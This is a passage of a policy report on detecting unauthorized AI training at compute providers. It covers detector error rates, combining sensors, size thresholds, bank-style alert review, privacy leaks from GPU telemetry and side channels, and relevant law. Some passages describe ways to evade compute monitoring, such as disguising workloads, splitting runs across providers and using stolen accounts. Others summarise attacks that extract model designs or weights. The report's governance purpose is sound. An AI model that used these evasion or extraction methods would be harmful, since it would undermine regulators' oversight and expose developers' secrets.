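If errors in different time windows were independent, requiring several flagged windows before raising an alarm would nearly solve the problem. The chance that a permitted job is flagged in four windows out of four would be 0.0306^4, or about one in a million. The detection rate would fall only to 0.99^4, or 96%, and precision would be about 92%.

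However, monitoring windows from the same job aren't independent. An inference service that resembles training at noon probably still does at one o'clock. If 0.1% of permitted jobs always look like training, watching for longer can't bring the false-positive rate below 0.1%, and precision stays near 1%.

Kimpson and colleagues' method for combining five-minute readings of a building's power has the same limitation. In simulation, it reduced about 5,800 false detections to three false alarms. Errors at a real site could be more correlated, so Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with data from that site.

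Their method also has to restart periodically, because each quiet window tends to lower its running total. After a quiet month without a restart, a training run that produced the most extreme possible score in every window would typically need more than a day and a half to set off the alarm. With a daily restart and at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per site per day, 500 sites would average at most about one false alarm every two days. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers.

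When few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for this situation, in which people wait before responding to alarms.

### Comparing with declared work

Many permitted jobs are training. If 200,000 of the million jobs were permitted training, the classifier would correctly label about 198,000 of them as training, and each would raise an alarm unless the provider knew about it. Comparing the labels with customers' declarations removes those alarms. About 24,500 alarms remain from permitted jobs that the classifier mistook for training, so precision is still only 0.04%.

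Mistakes in the declarations also cause false alarms. If 1% of the customers with lawful training jobs forgot to declare them, there would be about 2,000 more alarms, which a better sensor could not prevent. Even a perfect classifier would then have a precision of 0.5%. These alarms might be quick to resolve, since the customer could correct the form.

Kimpson's monitor flagged only 0.6% of declared answer-writing windows on the test day, but it depends on complete declarations too.

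### Adding a second sensor

Suppose a provider adds a second sensor with the same error rates and raises an alarm only when both detect training. If the sensors' errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 0.0306 × 0.0306, or 0.094%. That gives about 940 false alarms and a precision of 1%.

Multiplying the two sensors' false-positive rates understates the combined rate if the same jobs trigger false alarms on both. A chip-level power sensor and a building's meter both measure power, so a large batch-inference job with a regular rhythm could trigger both. If a permitted job that triggers one sensor has a 30% chance of triggering the other, the combined false-positive rate is 0.0306 × 0.3, or 0.92%. That leaves about 9,200 false alarms, about ten times as many as if the sensors' errors were independent. A second sensor helps most when it measures something other than power,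 such as network traffic.

Requiring both sensors to agree also makes hiding easier, since a violator has to deceive only one of them. If a disguise cuts one sensor's detection rate to 43%, as in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the pair's rate can't exceed 43%. Rahman and Tajdari's argument that a violator must evade every layer of monitoring at once holds only if one sensor is enough to raise an alarm, and that rule would produce about 60,000 false alarms.

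### Ignoring small jobs

Checking only jobs above a certain size raises the base rate of violations among the jobs checked. Suppose only 1,000 of the million jobs use more than a thousand chips, and all ten violations are among them. The original detector would raise about 30 false alarms, and its precision would be 25%. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise one false alarm, and its precision would be 91%. Without the size limit, reaching that precision took a false-positive rate of one in a million.

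The benefit of a size limit depends on violations being large. If only three of the ten violations were large, precision at the 3.06% rate would fall to 9%, and the other seven would go unmonitored. A size limit suits the search for a leading model's training run but would exclude most thefts of computing power.

### Inspecting at random

Inspecting jobs at random is a poor way to find rare violations. Checking 1,000 of the million jobs would have a 1% chance of finding any of the ten violations. Checking 1,000 of the 30,600 alarms at random would find 32 times as many violations on average, so even a detector with 0.03% precision is useful for deciding where to look. But inspectors would still find only about a third of a violation, on average, per 1,000 alarms checked.

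Random inspection works much better among the 1,000 large jobs. Inspecting 100 of them each month would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten violations in the first month. A single run that lasted six months would have a 47% chance of being inspected, however well its operators had hidden it from the sensors. The inspections would also show what the detector was missing, because the detector doesn't determine which jobs are inspected.

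### A regulator's threshold and a provider's

The best threshold depends on the cost of missing a violation, M, and the cost of a false alarm, F. If p is the chance that a job is unauthorized given the evidence, investigating is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low, more sensitive threshold, and a provider to prefer a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Their classifier can use either threshold without retraining.

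Suppose a missed violation costs the public $1 billion and an investigation costs the regulator $5,000. Suppose also that a miss costs the provider $1 million and a false alarm costs it $20,000 in staff time and lost business. The regulator should then investigate any job with at least a one-in-200,000 chance of being a violation, while the provider should wait until the chance is about one in 50. If only about one in 3,100 alarms is a real violation, a precision of 0.03%, each alarm is worth investigating for the regulator but not for the provider.

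The next table applies these invented costs to three settings of an imaginary detector:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Missed violations | False alarms | Regulator's cost | Provider's cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 3.06% | 0.1 | 30,600 | $253 million | $612 million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $21 million |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 5 | 1 | $5.0 billion | $5 million |

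The regulator prefers the most sensitive setting, and the provider prefers the least sensitive. The regulator's preference is weaker if it also counts the provider's cost of $20,000 per false alarm, because the regulator's total cost at the most sensitive setting then rises to $865 million, not far below the $1.025 billion for the middle setting.

A shortage of investigators can make the middle setting a better choice than the most sensitive one. If the regulator can investigate only 1,000 alarms and picks them at random, it would find on average about a third of one violation at the most sensitive setting. The middle setting produces about 1,000 alarms in total, so the same staff would find about nine violations. Investigating the highest-scoring alarms first has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

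A law that only required providers to monitor for unauthorized training would let them set the threshold. Given the costs above, they would choose the setting that misses half the violations. A regulator that wanted a higher detection rate would have to require one, check it by running known training jobs on the provider's machines, and perhaps help pay for the extra false alarms.

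## Investigating alerts: what bank monitoring shows

After a detector raises an alarm, someone has to find out what caused it. Banks have done this kind of work for decades because governments require them to look for money laundering (disguising criminal money as lawful income). Anti-money-laundering monitoring is the largest working example of private companies screening their customers for the state. In the United States, about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency.

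### From a customer to a report

A bank starts by identifying its customer. If the customer is a company, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who runs it, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains. The bank checks these people's identities, but it may accept the company's word about who owns it unless it has a reason for doubt.

Software then screens the customer's transactions and raises an alert when something looks unusual. An employee reviews the alert and either closes it or investigates further.

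If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious-activity report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) gives the usual deadline as 30 days after the bank first detects the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Banks file a separate report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong.

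The bank must not tell the customer about a suspicious-activity report, since a warning could ruin an investigation or endanger the person who filed it. But the law normally allows the bank to ask where the money came from, discuss the transactions, and explain that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, gives these examples.

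A bank does not have to prove a crime to file a report. FinCEN stores the reports in a database that 464 government agencies can search, and those agencies decide what to investigate. The Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind this system, also protects banks from lawsuits over their reports, but not from lawsuits over what they do with the customer's account.

### How few alerts lead to an inquiry

US institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

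FinCEN's totals don't include the alerts that banks closed without filing a report. For those, the main source here is the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks. The institute is an industry body, so it has an interest in showing that the rules waste effort. In 2017, the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Multiplying the two shares gives

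- alerts that became reports = 640,000 ÷ 16,000,000 = 4%
- alerts that led to an inquiry = 4% × 4% = 0.16%

That is one alert in 625. This estimate is rough because it applies the median for some banks to the total for all banks.

Europe had a similar problem. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in its 2017 study *From Suspicion to Action* that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. Professional Security quotes Europol's estimate that authorities confiscated barely 1% of criminal proceeds. The UK and the Netherlands received over 65% of the EU's reports. Dutch institutions have to report "unusual" transactions, a lower standard than suspicion. Their reports rose from 2.3 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025).

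The 19 US banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion. If that was one year's spending, it comes to about $94,000 for each inquiry, although the money also paid for identity checks and 5.2 million cash reports. The US Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) studied 11 banks and estimated that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses in 2018 at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

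These figures are more encouraging for compute monitoring than they look. The 19 banks handled about 1,140 alerts per employee per year, even though those employees had other duties. At that rate, 27 people could review in a year the 30,600 false alarms that the detector in the previous section raised from a million jobs. A detector with poor precision may be practical if staff can close most alarms after a short check. But the survey doesn't show how many real crimes were among the 96% of alerts that the banks closed, so the reviews may have been quick because they were careless.

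### What investigators do with the reports

The inquiry rate excludes much of investigators' use of the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, most of them through their own connected systems.

When GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding existing cases.

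The US tax agency's criminal investigations show the same difference between starting a case and contributing to one. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of new investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, usually a suspicious-activity report, but the main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of them. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that criticizes the law, argues that the reports lost value for the fourth year in a row, citing the low share of cases that begin with one.

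A suspect's appearance in the database doesn't show that the report helped the investigation. About two-thirds of the main suspects had a cash report, which a bank would have filed even without any suspicion. FinCEN gives a 98% conviction rate for recent tax-agency cases involving reports, but no rate for cases without them. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO found that most agencies don't record how they use the reports or whether the reports affected a case. Without such records, nobody can calculate how many convictions depended on the reports.

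The evidence suggests that a report can become useful long after a bank files it. A compute provider's report about an unexplained cluster might likewise become useful a year later, when another provider reports the same customer, although it would not have stopped the first training run.

### Why banks report too much

A bank that fails to report a criminal can face a large penalty. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. An unnecessary report takes only some staff time, and the customer can't sue over it. Banks therefore have good reason to file reports they don't expect anyone to need.

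In *Greg Baer Testimony*, Baer (2017) made this argument to Congress for the banking industry and called such reports "defensive". He added that examiners can count the reports a bank files, but nobody measures whether those reports help investigators. At the time, institutions filed almost two million suspicious-activity reports a year, less than half the current number. Some of the growth may reflect more crime or better detection, so it doesn't prove that defensive reporting increased.

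Compute providers could end up in the same position. If the law heavily penalized missed violations and protected every report from lawsuits, a provider that would otherwise set a high threshold for reporting might report almost anything. A regulator would then receive more reports than it could investigate, and the important ones would be harder to find.

### Split deposits and closed accounts

Someone with $24,000 in cash could deposit $8,000 on each of three days so that no deposit triggers the automatic cash report. US law forbids splitting deposits to avoid the report, which is called structuring. But a café owner who takes in $8,000 of cash a week makes the same deposits just by banking each week's takings.

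Banks can't easily tell these customers apart, and they report many of them. About 1.3 million of the 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023 mentioned structuring, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). In its 2025 guidance, FinCEN explains that a bank doesn't have to report amounts near $10,000 unless it also has some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the rule.

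A law on compute structuring would need the same distinction. A developer may stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP because its budget ran out, or because it wants to stay below a 10^26 threshold. The law would have to allow training a smaller model and prohibit hiding parts of a larger run.

Banks can also save money by refusing customers who are likely to cause alerts. GAO found that some of the banks it studied limited higher-risk activities to manage their costs. Innocent customers then lose a service because they resemble suspicious ones, and criminals may move to a less careful bank. Rules that US regulators finalized in 2026 prohibit the regulators from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, but the rules don't stop banks from dropping customers who cost too much to monitor.

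A cloud company could likewise turn away a university laboratory because investigating alerts about its unusual jobs would cost more than its business is worth. If fewer than ten companies can host the training of a leading model, as Seferis and Fist assume, refusals by several of them could leave a lawful developer with nowhere to train one.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have been trying to reduce routine work so that banks can concentrate on serious cases. Under the October 2025 guidance, banks don't need to separately review a customer after each report or document every decision not to file one.

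In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader change. It would generally take significant action against a bank that had set up a proper monitoring program only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry the program out. This could weaken banks' incentive to file defensive reports. But Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director described much the same policy in 2014, so banks may not change their behavior much. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

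Regulators have also loosened identity checks. In August 2026, FinCEN made permanent the March 2025 exemption of US companies from reporting their owners to the government. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners, but since February 2026 they have not had to repeat the check for every new account. A proposal in November would write that relief into the regulation.

Higher thresholds would cut the number of reports more directly. FinCEN calculated that doubling both dollar thresholds would have reduced cash reports by 65% and suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they feared losing useful information.

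### What would transfer to computing

Banks and compute providers are in similar positions. Each sees activity that the government can't, nearly all its customers are honest, and it can report a suspicion without deciding whether anyone broke the law. Providers lack most of the institutions that make the banking system work:

| Part of the system | Banks | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Record format | A standard form | Each company's own logs and bills |
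| Receiving agency | FinCEN | No equivalent |
| Signs of suspicion | Published warnings about known schemes | Early research, mostly from laboratories |
| Sharing between companies | A legal channel | A possible breach of antitrust law |
| Feedback on outcomes | Limited | Almost no confirmed cases to learn from |

More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN can also ask institutions whether they have dealt with a particular suspect. In fiscal year 2025, it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A similar request to ten cloud companies could quickly reveal the other parts of a training run split among them, provided the customer used the same identity at each.

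An agency that collected reports from providers would have to protect those reports as well as investigate them. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found FinCEN had not met several of its data-protection duties.

Agreeing on signs of suspicion would be difficult because a published list also helps violators. A regulator could publish broad signs, such as a large cluster that doesn't match its declared use, and keep its classifier secret. The regulator would also have trouble learning which signs matter. Banks hear from fraud victims, and the FBI counted 2,795 convicted people with links to Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal year 2025. A secret training run has no obvious victim to report it, and there is no comparable set of convictions to study.

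Computing providers should find alerts easier to investigate than banks do. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider could have an experienced person review every alert about them. The quantities are also easier to interpret. The size of a $9,000 deposit doesn't show whether the money is criminal, but if the law restricts training runs above a certain size, a provider can compare that threshold directly with the most computing the rental allows. This second advantage disappears with stolen accounts, where the amount of computing may look normal.

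### Reviewing one compute alert

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips and declares that they will serve a finished model. After four weeks, a classifier labels the work as training. A provider could adapt the banks' process as follows:

1. **Save the evidence.** Staff preserve the alert, the readings behind it, and the login, billing and network records before the provider's systems delete them. They also note which version of the classifier raised the alarm and at what threshold.

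2. **Check the detector.** If many unrelated customers set off the same alarm after a software update, the detector is probably at fault. Otherwise, staff look at a different kind of evidence, such as whether the cluster's network traffic looks like training or like an ordinary service.

3. **Look for permission.** The customer may have filed a new declaration under another project name or received approval for a training run. If so, staff correct the record and close the alert.

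4. **Check who is using the account.** Staff look for the signs of stolen access described earlier. If they find any, they should contact the account holder through a phone number or address they verified earlier, because the thief may control the account's current email. A confirmed theft becomes a security incident, and the account holder is a victim, not a suspect.

5. **Calculate the size.** If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, the total is

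   2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,419,200 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Even at 100% utilization, with 8-bit arithmetic doubling the speed, the rental could not have exceeded 9.7 × 10^24 operations, so by itself it is below a threshold of 10^25. Staff still need to check for earlier rentals and related accounts, since this rental could be one part of a larger run.

6. **Ask the customer.** Unless the law forbids contact or a warning could destroy evidence, staff ask what the chips are doing and why it differs from the declaration. A neutral question gives an honest customer a chance to fix a mistake. Staff then compare the answer with the records. For example, a customer who claims to be processing documents in batches should be able to show when those batches started and finished.

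7. **Have a second person decide.** That person can close the alert, ask for more evidence or send a report to the authority. The report should separate what the provider measured from what it inferred, and include any innocent explanation that it couldn't rule out. Any decision to suspend the job needs its own rules.

8. **Record the outcome.** The authority should tell the provider whether the report was useful, which US banks seldom learn. The provider should also have someone else recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If the second reviewer finds violations in that sample, the first review is closing alerts too quickly.

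## Limiting what monitoring reveals about customers

The records a provider keeps to catch violations mostly describe customers who did nothing wrong. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method largely avoids this privacy problem because it is "content-agnostic", meaning that the classifier reads nine physical counters and never a customer's code, weights or data.

That is true of what the classifier reads, but someone who obtains the readings might infer things the counters don't measure directly.

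### What slow readings can reveal

The nine counters can't reveal everything users write on a busy chip. If each reading could take a million different values, the nine together would carry about 180 bits a second. A chip serving many users might process 1,000 tokens a second, and a good language model can compress ordinary English to roughly 3 bits a token, so encoding the text would take about 3,000 bits a second. For a chip serving one person at 50 tokens a second, the text would take only 150 bits a second, so this argument doesn't rule out a leak in that case.

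Revealing a single fact about a model or a user takes far fewer bits. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary user account to read two of the nine counters, power and temperature, seven times a second for two minutes. Their classifier identified the family of eight published language models with 89% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common family. In two of the families, it could also tell models apart without error by their number of layers or attention heads (units that relate words to one another).

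Rahman and Tajdari say their telemetry does not access such design settings. The *Energon* result suggests that an observer can sometimes infer them anyway, at least for designs the classifier was trained on. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test one reading per second, but slower sampling might not do much to hide these settings. The models differed in average power and in how quickly the chip warmed up, and both differences are visible over two minutes even at a low sampling rate.

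Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tried to infer a user's age from a GPU's power use. They gave a language model comments by synthetic authors, then sent it unrelated public text. The model's memory of the comments slightly changed how much work it did on the new text, and therefore how long the GPU stayed busy. An account without access to the comments or the answers read the whole GPU's power every 20 milliseconds.

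The age estimates were off by 9.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. In a more controlled version, the error was 7.8 years. The signal is weak, the test used 60 synthetic people, and the method needed about five minutes of repeated requests per person. Fu and colleagues still conclude that cloud companies should treat a shared GPU's power readings as customer data.

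### Faster sensors reveal the model's design

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable. They took 47,000 readings a second and recovered the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks. The method required knowing the size of the input and worked best when trained on the same model of GPU. The input's values didn't affect the signal, so the sensor revealed the network's design but not the user's data.

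A slower sensor would have missed the shortest operations, but Gargiulo and Kulp's probe for detecting training took about 39,000 readings a second even at its reduced rate. A regulator's probe could therefore record almost as much detail as the sensor Maia and colleagues used to recover whole network designs. They tested much smaller networks on older GPUs, so a probe might reveal less about a large language model.

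*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recovered similar information from a GPU's radio emissions, using an antenna that fits in a backpack. Across five consumer GPUs, the method identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. It worked through a concrete wall and at up to 6 meters, but accuracy for layers fell to 42% at 7 meters. Large models run on many GPUs whose emissions would overlap, and Xiao and colleagues leave that case to future work.

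A probe close to the chip can also expose a model's weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from the units that GPUs use for matrix multiplication. They also detected some leakage from language models at a distance of one meter, through glass.

| Study | Readings per second | Access needed | What the readings revealed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | The chip's counters | Whether the chip was training a model |
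| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 7 | An ordinary account on the GPU | Which known type of model was running |
| Fu and colleagues | 50 | An account on the GPU, and requests to the user's session | A rough estimate of the user's age |
| Maia and colleagues | 47,000 | A sensor at the power cable | The sequence of operations |
| Xiao and colleagues | 8 million | An antenna within about 6 meters | Layers and their settings |

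Fast sampling reveals short operations, but slow sampling doesn't guarantee privacy. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the private text shifted the timing of a drop in power by about a second on average. Taking one reading per second would blur that difference, but repeated measurements might recover it.

### Text from a model's routing

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. A record of which experts were used is almost as revealing as the text itself. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies an open model that sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers.

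There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice carries at most log₂(35,960) = 15.1 bits. Together, the 24 layers could carry up to 363 bits per token, though Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements lower this limit to 206 because the model favors some combinations. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits.

Nuriyev and Kulp trained a second model to turn these choices back into text, and it recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages. They assumed the observer had every choice from every layer, and did not measure how well the method works with partial records or establish its limits on long passages.

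To obtain routing records, an observer would need access to the model's software or a side channel far more detailed than one power reading per second. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting these records as carefully as the text. None of the detectors described so far uses them, so a provider can leave them out of its monitoring without making those detectors less effective.

### Trade secrets, private lives and political surveillance

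For an AI company, the greatest risk is that a competitor learns its plans. The provider's estimate of total computing is revealing by itself. If a developer trains on r tokens for each weight, the formula given earlier becomes

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × (r × weights)

weights ≈ √(training FLOP ÷ 6r)

A model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have about 450 billion weights if it was trained on 20 tokens per weight, and 200 billion if it was trained on 100. The end of a months-long run suggests when the customer might launch the model, and the load on its inference servers later shows how popular the model is. Several large cloud companies also develop their own models, so the one monitoring a customer may be a direct competitor.

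Account records and content logs threaten individuals' privacy more than chip counters do. Identity checks collect names, documents and addresses, and login records show when someone was working. Prompts may include medical questions or confidential legal advice. Detecting stolen accounts can involve reading those prompts, so it may intrude on personal privacy more than detecting a large training run does.

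A government could also use monitoring against people it dislikes. If a group of journalists rented GPUs to search a million leaked documents, the provider's records would show who paid, when the work began and how large it was, even if nobody doing the monitoring read the documents. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities might be investigated repeatedly because their work looks unusual. Police or immigration authorities could later use records collected to enforce a rule on AI training, unless the law prevented it.

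### Monitoring data on the open internet

Some of this information has already been exposed by accident. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes research that Lava, a security company, published in October 2026. Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose monitoring data anyone could read over the internet without logging in. They belonged to about 300 organizations, nearly half of them in the US. Visitors could see which GPUs an organization had, how heavily it used them, and details of the systems around them.

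The exposed GPUs were worth about $100 million, or at most $50,000 per server. That is the price of about two H100s, so most of the servers were probably small compared with those used to train leading models.

Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring program, leaving the operator unable to see what its GPUs were doing. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw, but the data will still be exposed if operators continue to leave the monitoring page open to everyone. A law requiring more monitoring would create more of these pages, so it would also need to require access controls.

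### Heat, electricity and the US Constitution

US courts have considered whether a physical measurement can violate privacy when it records no words or images of people. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The government argued that the camera recorded only heat leaving the building. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was a search and normally required a warrant, because the camera revealed what was happening inside a home and the public didn't generally use such devices.

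The government's argument in *Kyllo* resembles the case for content-free telemetry, but the ruling relied heavily on the special status of the home. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed regulators to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. A data center is more like a chemical plant than a home, so *Kyllo* gives its owner little protection from thermal imaging.

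*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) concerned a city utility in Illinois that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court ruled that this was a search because the readings could reveal what people did at home. But it found the search reasonable because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police to obtain.

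The sampling rate and the purpose therefore matter legally as well as technically. Each of Rahman and Tajdari's counters produces 900 readings in the time a Naperville meter took to produce one. The Naperville meters measured electricity use in homes, however, so this comparison doesn't settle how a court would treat a data center.

### Records in a company's hands

Compute providers hold their customers' records, and US constitutional law has traditionally given people little protection for information they have shared with a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976).

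*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the rule. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that they needed one, because the records gave a detailed history of his movements and he could hardly avoid creating them. It called the decision narrow and left the rule for ordinary business records in place. A customer could argue that months of prompts or login records are equally revealing, but a company's monthly GPU hours look more like a bank statement.

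Providers have some rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A compute provider could make a similar argument against unlimited demands for customer records.

These constitutional limits apply to governments. A provider that monitors customers for its own reasons mainly has to follow privacy statutes and its contracts. If the government compels it to monitor, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and apply the constitutional limits too.

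### The Sacramento searches

The closest precedent for scanning every customer comes from electricity records. For more than a decade, Sacramento's public utility searched its customers' meter data at the request of police, who were looking for homes where people might be growing cannabis. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented people challenging the practice, says the utility searched the records of 650,000 customers and sent police more than 33,000 tips about homes with high electricity use.

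In November 2025, a Sacramento County judge ruled that the program violated a California law on the privacy of electricity data. The law allowed the utility to help with investigations, but the judge found that searching whole postal areas without a reported crime was not an investigation. The court rejected a separate claim under the state constitution, so the residents' win depended on that law.

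The utility had collected the data to run an electricity service, but the police used it for another purpose. The same could happen with compute records. A monitoring law could prevent this by listing the permitted uses and prohibiting all others, including searching every customer's records for signs of a crime.

### European rules and trade-secret law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which is information about identifiable people. It limits organizations to the data they need for a stated purpose and requires them to delete or anonymize it when they no longer need it. A log showing which employee started a job is personal data, but the power use of a company's cluster usually isn't.

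In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court also found that records of calls and messages can reveal a great deal about people's private lives, even without the content. It struck down a law that made telecom companies keep such records on everyone for six months to two years. A law that required providers to keep detailed records on every user could face the same objection.

Trade-secret law gives companies some protection. EU and US law both protect information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that left its monitoring page open to the internet might lose this protection. Trade-secret law generally doesn't let a company withhold a report that another law requires, but it can restrict what the authority does with it. US federal employees, for example, commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without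 legal authorization.

| Protection | People | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* | Yes, in their homes | Little for a data center |
| *Naperville* | Yes, in their homes | Not decided |
| *Carpenter* | Yes, for detailed location records | Probably not |
| *Patel* | Not the hotel's guests | Yes, the business that holds the records |
| California's electricity-data law | Yes, as customers | Probably, as customers |
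| GDPR | Yes | Only indirectly, through data about staff and users |
| Trade-secret law | Rarely relevant | Yes, if they protected the secret |

### Keeping the readings on site

A monitor could classify work inside the data center and send the regulator only the result. But sending a label every 30 seconds would still reveal the customer's training schedule. Reporting only work that doesn't match the customer's declaration would be safer.

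But the regulator then can't check an alarm against the original readings. The site could store them in encrypted form and release them only after an alarm. Storage would be cheap, because if each reading took 4 bytes, nine readings a second would come to about 3 megabytes per chip per day, or 0.9 terabytes for 10,000 chips over a month. The regulator could keep a hash of each day's readings to check whether the operator had changed them later.

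On-site classification also gives the company being monitored possession of the classifier. To stay secret, the classifier would need to run on protected hardware that the company can't inspect.

### Collecting less data

Coarse sampling does little harm to detection when the detector already works with slow readings, as it does with the nine counters. But finding a training rhythm in a building's power use requires faster readings.

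Storing only 20-millisecond averages from a probe on the power cable may be a useful compromise between detection and privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for finding weight updates compares averages over that interval, and recording only 50 values a second would hide most of the short operations that Maia and colleagues used. Researchers would have to test whether the rest of the detector still worked. Some risk would remain, because Fu and colleagues inferred age from 50 readings a second.

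Keeping records only briefly limits what a thief or a future government can obtain. But if providers deleted everything after 30 days, nobody could add up the computing used by a training run that moved among four providers over a year. Providers could instead delete the detailed readings and keep monthly totals for large customers. They would still have to save the evidence for any open investigation.

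A size threshold protects the most people. In the earlier example, monitoring only jobs on more than a thousand chips would leave 99.9% of jobs unmonitored, including nearly all those run by journalists and university researchers. Account owners could use alerts to catch some of the stolen computing below the threshold, and the provider wouldn't have to send anything to a regulator.

### Hiding the data from the provider

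Confidential computing stops the provider from reading a customer's memory, but the chip's power use may still reveal something about the data. *TranScope* (2026) reports that a processor's power use differed by 2.6% to 4.5% between text from a model's training data and other text, even with Intel's protected-memory feature switched on. This might let an observer learn whether someone's writing was in the training data. The evidence is uncertain, because the paper's main classifier test compared film reviews with random sequences and may have detected only the difference between real text and nonsense.

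After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA advised customers to turn telemetry off for confidential computing and for GPUs shared among several customers. Turning it off completely would also deprive any monitor that relies on the counters of its data. A better arrangement would block other customers from reading the counters but give the provider or regulator access through a separate, restricted channel. Some information could still leak. *NVBleed* (2025) identified programs partly by timing traffic between GPUs, which works even if the driver's performance counters are off.

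### Warrants and audits

A law could let providers use power and billing records to look for violations but require a warrant before anyone reads prompts, code or training data. US practice is already similar. Investigators usually get a warrant for the contents of an online account, but can often get names, login times and payment details with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval.

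A warrant requires probable cause, roughly a fair probability that a search will find evidence of a crime. An alarm that is correct 0.03% of the time, as in the earlier example, falls far short of that standard. Investigators would first need more evidence from network traffic, billing or the customer's answers. This requirement protects innocent customers but delays the investigation. An emergency exception would need strict limits to keep it from becoming routine.

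Independent auditors could check whether officials follow these rules. Every search of the records should leave a log entry showing who ran it, which customers it covered and the reason for it. In Sacramento, such a log would have shown repeated searches of entire ZIP codes. Auditors should also check that the provider deletes data on time and that no monitoring page is open to the internet.

Auditing costs money and gives another group access to sensitive records, but auditors could do much of the work from the search log without seeing customer data. They could also plant records of fictional customers and check whether anyone looked at them without a valid reason.

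## Suspending a workload on suspicion

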